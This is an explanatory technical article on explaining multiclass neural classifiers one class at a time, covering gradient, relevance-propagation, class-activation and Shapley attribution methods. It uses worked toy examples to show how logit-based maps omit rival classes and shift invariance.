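# Per-class analysis of neural classifiers and the interactions between classes it leaves out

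## What does it mean to explain a classifier one class at a time?

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. For each input, it computes a numerical score for every class. Per-class analysis explains one of these scores alone, as if the network were a yes-or-no detector for that class. For example, it might identify which pixels raised the score for "lynx". The explanation leaves out all the other classes, which are called rival classes.

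People want such explanations because a classifier can be accurate on familiar data for bad reasons. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, describe a classifier of land birds and waterbirds that scored 98% on birds photographed in their usual habitat and 41% on birds against the wrong background. It had learned to use the background as well as the bird. A good explanation would show this before the classifier was used on birds outside their usual habitat.

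The explanations come in several forms. An attribution map scores how much each input feature or pixel contributed to a chosen output. For text, it usually gives one importance score per word or word fragment, as Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen internal activations to find out what information a layer holds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to work on language from about 2015 onwards, in which researchers tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be recovered from a layer. Both kinds of explanation can look convincing but lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes and does.

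### Logits, softmax and sigmoid outputs

The logit of class k, z_k, is the raw score that the network gives the class before any conversion to a probability. The word comes from statistics, where it means the log-odds of a probability p, log(p / (1 - p)), as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains. Deep learning researchers now use it for any raw class score.

Softmax is the function that turns all K logits into probabilities:

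p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) lists three properties of the softmax output: every probability is positive, the probabilities sum to one, and larger logits give higher probabilities. The third property holds between classes on the same input, but a class's probability does not necessarily rise when its logit rises from one input to another, because the denominator also depends on the other classes' logits.

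For example, a toy classifier has three classes (cat, lynx and truck) and two input features (fur and ear tufts). Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, and both features equal 1 for the input image.

| Class | Weight on fur | Weight on ear tufts | Logit | Softmax probability | Sigmoid of the same logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.119 | 0.953 |
| Lynx | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.876 | 0.993 |
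| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.500 |

The exponentials of the logits are about 20.1, 148.4 and 1, which add up to 169.5. Dividing each by that total gives the softmax column. The logit for lynx is 2 higher than the logit for cat, so its probability is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as large. The difference between two classes' logits is called their margin.

The last column uses sigmoid outputs instead. Each output converts its own logit to a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(-z_k)), without reference to the other classes. The three probabilities here sum to about 2.4, which is fine if the classes can occur together. A logit of 0 for truck means even odds under a sigmoid but has no fixed meaning under softmax, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged (shift invariance).

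Which conversion makes sense depends on the task. In multiclass classification each input belongs to exactly one class, and softmax builds in that assumption. In multilabel classification an input can have several labels, so a photograph of a cat asleep on a truck should be labelled both "cat" and "truck". The manual page *Multiclass and multilabel algorithms*, for the Python library scikit-learn, also calls this task "any-of classification". Rifkin (2006), in the MIT lecture *Multiclass Classification*, said that the multilabel task in its basic form "decomposes trivially" into unlinked binary problems. It is therefore natural to try explaining one label at a time, although the outputs may not be independent after training. In the multiclass task the classes are linked by definition. *Softmax regression*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, describes this link as competition,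 in which a large weight on a feature need not favour its class because a rival class may have a larger weight on the same feature.

The toy table starts with features such as "fur" and "ear tufts", but a real network has to compute its features from pixels. It does this over many layers, and only the final layer has weights that belong to particular classes. So Setpal and Liu write the network as a backbone shared by all classes, followed by a linear classifier, which is the part the toy table illustrates. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), one of the founding papers on explaining image classifiers, examined a network with 1,000 outputs connected to a layer of 4,096 units. Each class therefore had about 4,096 weights of its own and shared all earlier weights with the other 999 classes.

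### One network is not K classifiers

Splitting a many-class problem into yes-or-no problems is a much older practice than deep learning. Some classification methods handle only two classes, and the usual way to extend them is the one-versus-rest reduction (also called one-vs-all or one-against-all). *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015) describes the plain version as a script that runs through the data K times, each time relabelling the examples as "class k" or "anything else", and fits K separate binary models. At test time, all K models receive the new input, and Faouzi and Colliot (2023), in *Classic machine learning methods*, choose the class whose model is most confident. They call the strategy a good default because one model characterises each class, so one can learn about the class by inspecting that model.

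The main alternative is one-versus-one, which fits a binary classifier for every pair of classes and predicts the class with the most votes. This keeps other classes out of each comparison, but K classes require K(K - 1)/2 classifiers, which is 45 for ten digits and 499,500 for a thousand image classes. Faouzi and Colliot also find it harder to interpret, since a pairwise win with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99.

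Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, argued from experiments and a critical review of earlier work that one-versus-rest predicts as accurately as any other multiclass scheme, provided that the binary classifiers are well tuned. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (2009) states the theoretical objection that, with noisy labels, even optimal binary classifiers may fail to combine into an optimal multiclass one. Suppose that for some input the true chances are 40% cat, 30% lynx and 30% truck. The best yes-or-no answer to "is it a cat?" is no, and the same is true for lynx and truck. The three optimal classifiers therefore reject every class, even though "cat" is the best guess. Comparing accurate confidences would identify "cat" here, but the yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to determine the best class.

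Per-class analysis treats a network as a set of one-versus-rest classifiers, although it wasn't trained that way. There is no separate cat model, only one network, and the analyst looks at one of its outputs. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, use the term "marginal" for the opposite extreme, a classifier whose score for each class depends only on that class and its own training examples. Classes then compete only when the classifier picks the highest score. Naive Bayes is marginal because it estimates separately what the examples of each class look like, but softmax regression and multilayer neural networks are not. One-versus-rest training falls in between, since the cat model has its own parameters but uses the lynx pictures as negative examples.

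A single training step shows the coupling between classes in a softmax network. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the network gave the correct class. The University of Edinburgh notes derive the resulting update for softmax regression: the weights of class k move in proportion to (y_k - p_k) times the input, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Suppose the toy image, with its logits of 3, 5 and 0, is really a cat. The factor for cat is 1 - 0.119 = 0.881, a large upward push because lynx has the higher score. A separately trained cat model with the same logit of 3 would already put the probability of cat at 0.953, so its factor would be only 0.047, regardless of the lynx model's output. The softmax update for cat therefore depends on how the cat logit compares with the other logits, not just on its own value.

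### Why people explain one output anyway

The first reason to explain one class at a time is mechanical. Many attribution methods use gradients, and a gradient measures how one number changes when each input changes a little. A network with a thousand outputs has a thousand gradients for each example, so the user has to choose one. In the popular software library Captum, users of one such method make this choice with an argument called "target", according to the manual page *Integrated Gradients*. For classification, this is usually the index of the target class, and users can omit it only if the network returns a single value per example.

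Shapley values, which come from game theory, also require the output being explained to be a single number. They divide a payoff among the members of a team by averaging what each member adds to every possible partial team. In machine learning, the input features are the team and the model's output is the payoff. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, point out that a two-class prediction meets this requirement because the two probabilities sum to one, so either determines the other. With more classes, they write, people typically compute Shapley values for each class separately and lose information about how the probabilities relate to one another.

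In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) reduce a classifier's output to one number in two ways. Their main example is FinBERT, a language model that gives a financial text probabilities of being positive, neutral or negative. These classes have an order, so Chen and Guo subtract the negative probability from the positive one and explain the resulting sentiment score. The score is about 0.94 for a sentence about strong quarterly earnings and -0.04 for a bland comparison sentence. The Shapley values divide the difference into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and -0.02 for "for this quarter". Business sectors such as finance and technology have no such order. For multiclass problems in general, Chen and Guo treat each class's probability separately, which they call one-vs-rest.

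A second motive is that researchers may want to exclude the competing classes. Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximised the score for a class, to see what the network had learned about it. They maximised the logit rather than the softmax probability because they thought an image could raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes, which reveals little about the class of interest. They also tried the probability and found the pictures less striking. The logit is a sensible choice for studying what the network associates with lynxes, but it has since also been used to explain why a network chose "lynx" over "cat" for a given photograph, which is a different question. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that most methods in one large family of heat maps still start from the logit, and that the choice between logit and probability is still debated.

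Single outputs are also easy to read. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, give the example of a model that predicts death from pneumonia, a yes-or-no outcome, by adding up one curve per patient feature. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see that risk is flat until 50, climbs faster after 67, and makes an odd jump at 85. Looking at one class at a time can also reveal errors. Katehara, Beauxis-Aussalet and Alsallakh (2017), in *Prediction Scores as a Window into Classifier Behavior*, built a tool for per-class analysis of prediction scores and tried it on handwritten digits. Almost all the images that got a score between 20% and 40% for "5" were fives that the classifier had misread, mostly as threes. The evidence was in the scores for a class the classifier had not chosen, and they note that people often ignore such scores.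 *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) similarly criticizes attribution pipelines that explain the predicted class and discard the evidence for competing classes.

Finally, people would like to reuse the many explanation methods that exist for binary classifiers. These methods need a single number to explain, which can be a difference between two classes' scores instead of one class's logit. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) extends its algorithms to many classes by building a new binary output, the winner's score minus either the best rival's score or that of a named rival. For the toy image, both the best-rival version and the lynx-against-cat version give 5 - 3 = 2.

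### The case of two classes

The habits of binary explanation rest on a small piece of algebra. Take a softmax over two classes and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_1):

p_1 = exp(z_1) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(z_1 - z_2)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid of z_1 - z_2, so a two-class softmax is equivalent to one sigmoid output whose logit is the margin between the classes. In practice, a binary classifier usually has just that one output.

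Without truck, the toy example has two classes, lynx with weights (2, 3) and cat with weights (2, 1), so the single output for "lynx rather than cat" has weights (0, 2). Its logit is 2 and the probability of lynx is 0.881. Fur has zero weight because it supports both animals equally and cannot help to tell them apart. An explanation of this output therefore attributes the whole logit to the ear tufts, even if the person explaining it never considers the rival class.

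This is why the doctor can trust the age curve, because with everything else about the patient fixed, the probability of death rises and falls with the curve. Setpal and Liu similarly call heat maps "intrinsically contrastive" when a binary classifier has one sigmoid output. That output already reflects the difference between the two classes' scores. A softmax network with three or more classes has a separate logit for each class, with no other class's logit subtracted from it, so a single logit may not contain the comparison.

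## How are attribution maps computed for a single class?

Once the user has picked a class, an attribution method works back from that class's output to the input features. This output is usually the class's logit, but it can also be its probability. The choice of class normally determines only which output the method starts from. The rest of the computation would be the same for a network with a single output.

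### Gradients and contributions

The simplest map uses the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, whose logit for class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the bias. The size of each weight then indicates how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network is not linear, but for small changes to a given image a linear function approximates it well. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the logit:

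G_i = ∂z_c / ∂x_i

Here x_i is the value of pixel or feature i. One backward pass through the network, which is also used to compute weight updates in training, gives all the derivatives at once. To select a class, the backward pass starts with a 1 at that class's logit and a 0 at every other logit, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) describe in *Grad-CAM*. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

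A derivative measures how sensitive the logit is to a pixel, but not how much the pixel contributed to the logit's current value. For that, input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

A_i = x_i × ∂z_c / ∂x_i

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) compares this step to reading a regression model. The coefficients describe the model in general, and each coefficient times its feature value describes one prediction.

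In the toy classifier, the cat logit has a weight of 2 on fur and 1 on ear tufts, and both features equal 1. Input times gradient for cat is therefore 2 for fur and 1 for tufts, which add up to the cat logit of 3. Both features appear to count in favour of cat. The map does not show that the lynx logit is higher for this image, or that the ear tufts are the reason.

Gradients can also miss an input's contribution for reasons unrelated to rival classes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 - max(0, 1 - x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both the gradient and input times gradient give x no credit, even though f would drop from 1 to 0 if x were 0.

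Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x', such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂S_c / ∂x_i, taken at x' + α(x - x')

S_c is the output to explain, and the class appears nowhere else. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the average takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The method is still used, and Captum provides it. For the toy cat logit, with a baseline of zero, the method again gives 2 and 1 because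 the logit is linear and its gradient is constant along the path.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route. Their method treats the class's output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it down the network one layer at a time. Each unit k divides its relevance R_k among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

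R_(i←k) = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to unit k. Each unit adds up the shares it receives from all the units above it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the output at the top. For the toy cat logit, the relevance of 3 splits in proportion to 2 and 1.

*What is relevant in a text document?* describes running the procedure once for each class of interest when a classifier has many classes. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts from the class's output with the softmax removed. Bach and colleagues, however, set up the method for yes-or-no classifiers, such as "cat" or "no cat", where a positive output means that a cat is present, a negative output means that it is absent, and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. A softmax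 logit has no such zero point, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the cat logit is 3, the relevances still add up to 3, but that total no longer measures the evidence that a cat is present.

In networks that contain only linear layers, max-pooling and ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), the basic rule gives exactly the same result as input times gradient. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites three earlier papers for this equivalence. Many users have preferred modified rules that give cleaner pictures, but several of those rules respond very little to the choice of class.

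### Class activation maps

Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. Class activation maps avoid this by stopping at the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer produces feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each location. The grids measure 14 by 14 in VGG-16, an image classifier often used in such experiments. The method computes one attribution per grid cell and enlarges the result to cover the photograph.

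The original version, CAM, works only for networks that average each feature map into a single number and then apply one linear layer. It multiplies each feature map by the class's weight for it and adds up the results. Selvaraju and colleagues extended the idea to other convolutional networks with Grad-CAM, which replaces the weight by an average gradient:

α_f = average over all locations of ∂z_c / ∂A_f

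Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σ_f α_f A_f)

A_f is feature map f, and the attribution map depends on the class through z_c. The ReLU sets negative values in the attribution map to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted the map to show only evidence for the class, and they expected negative regions to belong to other categories in the image. Grad-CAM therefore discards negative evidence even for the class it explains.

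Averaging the gradient can also put evidence in the wrong place. Suppose that a network has one feature map with two locations, whose activations are 2 and 4, and that the cat logit weights them by 3 and -1. The logit is 6 - 4 = 2. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 1 and gives the locations 2 and 4, so the location that lowered the logit gets the higher value. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

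HiResCAM map = Σ_f (∂z_c / ∂A_f) × A_f, location by location

This gives 6 and -4. If a single linear layer follows the feature maps, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the map's entries are the terms the network adds up to get the logit. They therefore sum to the logit minus any bias.

Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps, after rescaling, for networks that average each feature map before the linear layer, because every location in a feature map then has the same weight. Many popular networks do this, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM comes with a guarantee.

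Class activation maps are still in use. In 2026, Setpal and Liu used HiResCAM to measure how much the background in bird images contributed to each logit, then based a new training loss on a variant of it.

### Shapley values

The methods so far need access to the network's internals. Others only change the input and observe the chosen output. The earliest of these for deep networks, occlusion, slides a grey square over the image and records how the prediction changes, as Abhishek and Kamath (2022) recount in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*. The result depends on which other features are present at the time. Shapley values deal with this by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added:

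φ_i = average over all orders of [S_c(features before i, plus i) - S_c(features before i)]

In the toy example, the order matters for the cat probability but not for the cat logit, where the values are again 2 and 1. If a missing feature counts as 0, the network gives cat a probability of 0.333 with neither feature, 0.468 with fur alone, 0.114 with ear tufts alone and 0.119 with both. Fur adds 0.135 when it comes first and 0.004 when it comes second, an average of 0.070. Ear tufts change the probability by -0.219 when they come first and by -0.350 when they come second, an average of -0.284. The two averages add up to the total change from 0.333 to 0.119.

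Shapley values take a lot of computation for images. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so Sundararajan and colleagues note that going through them in even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Many of the intermediate inputs are also unlike anything in the training data, which they suspect could produce misleading attributions. Shapley values are more practical for short texts and tables, and researchers were still applying them to classifiers in 2026, as in Chen and Guo's analysis of financial sentences.

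### Logit, probability or log-probability

In the Shapley example, ear tufts counted in favour of cat when the target was the logit and against cat when it was the probability. The reason is clear from the gradients of the possible targets. The log-probability of class c is

log p_c = z_c - log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the last term is the average of all the logits' derivatives, weighted by the classes' probabilities. The derivative of p_c is p_c times the derivative of log p_c. The three gradients are therefore:

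- Logit: ∂z_c / ∂x_i
- Log-probability: ∂z_c / ∂x_i - Σ_j p_j ∂z_j / ∂x_i
- Probability: p_c × (∂z_c / ∂x_i - Σ_j p_j ∂z_j / ∂x_i)

Only the logit's gradient leaves out the other classes. The other two compare the class with its rivals, with more weight on the more probable ones. In the toy example, input times gradient for cat gives:

| Target | Fur | Ear tufts |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 |
| Log-probability | 0.012 | -1.745 |
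| Probability | 0.001 | -0.207 |

Making the ear tufts one unit more prominent would raise the cat logit by 1 but the lynx logit by 3, so the probability of cat would fall. More fur would raise both logits equally, so it would lower only the probability of truck, which is already less than 1%, and the probability of cat would hardly change.

The last two rows differ only by the factor p_c, which is the same for every feature, so the two targets give the same map for any method that uses the gradient at a single input and then rescales the map. This explains why Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, could barely see a difference between probability and log-probability when they used Grad-CAM on VGG19, a larger relative of VGG-16. They did see a difference for a variant that adds up gradients along a path, where p_c changes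 from point to point.

Logits are useful in practice because the gradients of the probability and log-probability vanish when the network is confident in the chosen class. As p_c approaches 1, the weighted average of the derivatives approaches the derivative of z_c, so the difference between them goes to zero. In the toy image, the derivative of the lynx probability with respect to ear tufts is 0.22. If the tufts had a value of 5 instead of 1, the network would be almost certain of lynx and this derivative would be about 0.00009, while the derivative of the lynx logit would still be 3. Rescaling the map for display can undo a uniform shrinkage, but it also magnifies rounding errors and hides the difference in size between maps for different images. The log-probability improves on the probability only when the chosen class has a very low probability, since its gradient lacks the factor p_c.

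In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 assigned more than 0.9999 probability to "airliner" and about 10^-20 to "boxer", the dog's breed. Grad-CAM on the boxer logit still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, and it is useful for finding objects. It is less reassuring as an explanation of the network's output, because the map looks much the same whether the network assigns "boxer" a high probability or almost none.

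The argument for using probabilities is that the classifier outputs them and is trained to raise the probability of the correct class. Lerma and Lucas show that the gradient of that probability is enough to calculate how a feature affects the cross-entropy loss, whereas using logits requires all of their gradients. The log-probability is even closer to the loss, which is its negative. Setpal and Liu describe an earlier training method, *Right for the Right Reasons*, that penalises the gradient of the log-probability at input features that should not matter. Probabilities also avoid an ambiguity in logit maps, which can change when the same term is added to every logit, even though the predictions stay the same.

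Lerma and Lucas conclude that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits, while methods that average gradients over a path may do better with probabilities. A path from a neutral baseline passes through inputs where the network is still undecided, so the gradients along it do not all vanish. For the toy cat probability, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give about 0.058 for fur and -0.273 for tufts, similar to the Shapley values. Their recommendation is plausible, but it rests on the algebra and a few example maps, not a systematic test. They also write that integrated gradients can use only probabilities, because two networks may agree on every probability and have different logits. That seems too strong, because completeness holds for any output that is differentiable almost everywhere, including a logit, although the two networks would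 then get different maps for the same predictions.

Users may choose between logits and probabilities without noticing. Captum's "target" argument selects the class's entry in the network's output, which is a logit if the network's code ends with the linear layer and a probability if it ends with a softmax. Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM software that used probabilities, although the original method uses logits. Two people who report "Grad-CAM for cat" may therefore have explained different quantities.

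### Maps that hardly depend on the class

Some methods start from the chosen class but produce nearly the same map for every class. The best-known example is guided backpropagation, which became popular because its maps are much sharper than plain gradients. Normally, a gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients at each ReLU. The older DeconvNet method blocks negative gradients regardless of whether the unit was active, and lets positive ones through.

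In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why guided backpropagation produces similar maps for different classes, using a small convolutional network with random weights. A filter is active on a patch of the image if its weights match the patch to some degree, so the weights of all the active filters average out to something like the patch itself. The true gradient multiplies these filters by a mixture of positive and negative class weights, which cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights, so the filters add up to the image. Different classes have different positive weights, but with enough filters the average is the same. In a trained network the early filters respond mainly to edges, so the map looks like a clean drawing of the photograph, and people can easily mistake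 it for a good explanation.

Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they picked two of VGG-16's logits at random and measured the distance between their maps. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in the trained network and in one with random weights. A large distance does not show that gradient maps are good explanations, because noise can also make two maps differ. The small distances are more informative, because a map that is the same for every class cannot explain why the network scored one class higher than another.

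People also have trouble telling which class a map was computed for. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two labelled kinds of object, showed 43 online workers maps for one of the two, and asked which it was. Over 90 image-category pairs, with nine ratings each, the workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with DeconvNet. Multiplying either map by the Grad-CAM map for the same class raised the figure to 61%. The improvement must come from Grad-CAM, the only thing added, but 61% is still far from reliable.

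Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation are insensitive for a different reason. One common variant passes down only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices brings every starting vector towards the same direction. For example, suppose each layer has two units and sends 60% of a unit's relevance straight down and 40% to its neighbour. The explanation of cat starts as (1, 0) and that of lynx as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the two explanations are almost identical before the relevance reaches the pixels.

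Sixt and colleagues tested this on real networks by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 validation images. They used a similarity index that gives identical images a score of 1. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The unaffected methods included the basic relevance rule and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions interact. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and Shapley-based methods also avoid this problem because they use true gradients or treat the network as a black box.

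The distance between two classes' maps can also overstate how sensitive a method is to the class. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) compared the maps for two fixed classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. Deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the positive-only rule, had a larger average distance than guided backpropagation. In individual images, however, the two deep Taylor maps were nearly identical whenever both logits had the same sign. When the signs differed, the map for the negative logit was zero everywhere, and this alone produced the large distance.

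Sixt and colleagues suggest that these failures went largely unnoticed partly because standard image datasets show only one kind of object per picture. A map that outlines that object looks right for the predicted class, and the error appears only when someone computes the map for another class.

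## What does a single class's score leave out?

An attribution method can describe a class's logit exactly and still mislead people about the classifier, because softmax predictions depend only on the differences between logits. In the toy classifier, each logit is a weighted sum, so each feature's contribution to it is known exactly. But the cat logit alone does not show whether ear tufts make "cat" more or less likely, whether the effect of fur depends on the tufts, or whether the classifier can ever choose "cat".

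### Adding the same amount to every logit

Shift invariance holds because adding t to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(t), which cancels. The amount can differ from one input to another. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, draw the consequence for explanations. Take any function g of the input and add it to all the logits:

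z'_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x)

Adding the same differentiable function of the input, g(x), to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g. The probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same for every input, whatever g is. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

In the toy classifier, subtracting 2 from every class's weight on ear tufts is a shift of this kind, with g equal to -2 times the tufts:

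| Class | Weights on fur and tufts | Logit | New weights | New logit | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, 1 | 3 | 2, -1 | 1 | 0.119 |
| Lynx | 2, 3 | 5 | 2, 1 | 3 | 0.876 |
| Truck | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, -2 | -2 | 0.006 |

Input times gradient for the cat logit used to give the ear tufts 1 and now gives them -1. The two classifiers make the same predictions on every possible image, so no experiment on their predictions could determine which sign is right. The original 1 measures how much the ear tufts favour cat over truck, but only because truck's weights happen to be zero, which makes each logit equal to its margin over truck.

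*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks the invariance numerically on a random linear layer with ten classes. Adding the same vector to all ten weight vectors, along with a harmless change of coordinates, altered no probability by more than about 3 × 10^-14, which is rounding error. The invariance holds only if the shift is still equal across classes when it reaches the softmax. According to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), dividing all logits by a constant preserves the invariance, but some models apply a tanh function to each logit before the softmax, which makes a common shift unequal and changes the predictions.

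Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used the invariance to change Grad-CAM's heat maps. In VGG19, they summed all the activations at the top-left location of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original, but Grad-CAM on the logit now highlights the top-left corner, whether the image shows a football, a maze drawn on grass or a dog. Grad-CAM on the probability gives the same map as before.

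Further training would not repair the altered network. The loss does not depend on the added term, so no gradient passes back through it. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could plant such a change in a public model to undermine confidence in it, and that few people would notice because the outputs are identical. They show only a handful of images, but these are enough to establish that the attack is possible, since the algebra guarantees identical predictions.

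Smaller shifts affect class activation maps in the same way. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes how adding a constant to every class's weight for one feature map brightens or dims the heat map wherever that feature map is active. Setpal and Liu raise the same objection to HiResCAM. They instead map the difference between two classes' logits, which cancels any shift common to both.

Lerma and Lucas had to alter their network by hand, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large shift in the final layer. The factors y_k - p_k that scale each training step sum to zero over the classes, because the labels and the probabilities both sum to one. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the average of the classes' weight vectors at its initial value, which is close to zero if the initial weights were small and random. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the average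 further.

The logits of an ordinary network average roughly zero across classes, so each one roughly measures its class against the average class. This is better than using an arbitrary reference point, but the average weights every class equally. In a network with a thousand classes, lynx makes up only 0.1% of that average, even when it is the only plausible alternative to cat.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look sensible when they could be anything. If all classes are equally common, exp(z_k(x)) in a softmax classifier can be read as how probable the image x is among images of class k, up to a constant factor. The gradient of the lynx logit then shows how to make the image more typical of lynxes, which need not be what separates lynxes from cats. They suggest that gradients look sensible because training happens to bring this implied model of the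 images close to the real distribution.

They tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had a penalty that pulled the implied model towards the data, a second had a penalty that pushed it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured how well its accuracy held up. Accuracy held up best in the first and third networks and worst in the second. Gradients from the first and third also identified the pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did.

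The results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler one, that smoother networks have cleaner gradients. The third network's penalty on large gradients was not designed to model images. Yet when Srinivas and Fleuret generated images by following each network's logit gradients, an independent classifier recognised 80% of those from the third network, 73% from the first and 59% from the ordinary one. They recommend that practitioners avoid logit gradients, or use them only with networks trained in one of these two ways. Both penalties reduced accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% with the first and to 76.6% with the third.

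Switching to the loss or the probability removes the arbitrary shift but does not make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss can change its gradient greatly while hardly changing the loss. A classifier with a single output would have this problem too, since it does not depend on rival classes.

### A higher logit with a lower probability

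In the Shapley example, adding ear tufts to an image with fur raises the cat logit from 2 to 3 but the lynx logit from 2 to 5, so the probability of cat falls from about 0.468 to 0.119. The tufts correctly count as positive in an explanation of the cat logit, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that they made the classifier favour "cat".

The derivatives of the softmax function show what the single logit leaves out:

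- ∂p_i / ∂z_i = p_i (1 - p_i)
- ∂p_i / ∂z_j = -p_i p_j, for every other class j

A class's probability rises with its own logit and falls as any other logit rises, with the logits of the more probable classes lowering it most. For the toy image with both features, the derivative of the cat probability is 0.104 with respect to the cat logit, -0.104 with respect to the lynx logit and -0.001 with respect to the truck logit. These sum to zero apart from rounding, as shift invariance requires. The lynx logit therefore affects the cat probability almost as much as the cat logit does.

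A feature's total effect is the sum of its effects on each logit, each multiplied by the derivative for that logit. For ear tufts, cat contributes 0.104 × 1, lynx contributes -0.104 × 3 and truck contributes nothing, for a total of -0.207. The logit explanation includes only the effect on the cat logit and omits the much larger contribution from lynx.

The total matches the probability gradient given earlier. In *ECSEL*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) derive that gradient for a classifier that gives each class an explicit formula. They conclude that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the average effect over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. For ear tufts, the weighted average is about 2.75, well above the effect of 1 on the cat logit.

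Heat maps follow the same arithmetic. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives a proof that, before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map for a class's probability combines the logit maps of all the classes:

E_c(probability) = p_c × Σ_k p_k (E_c - E_k)

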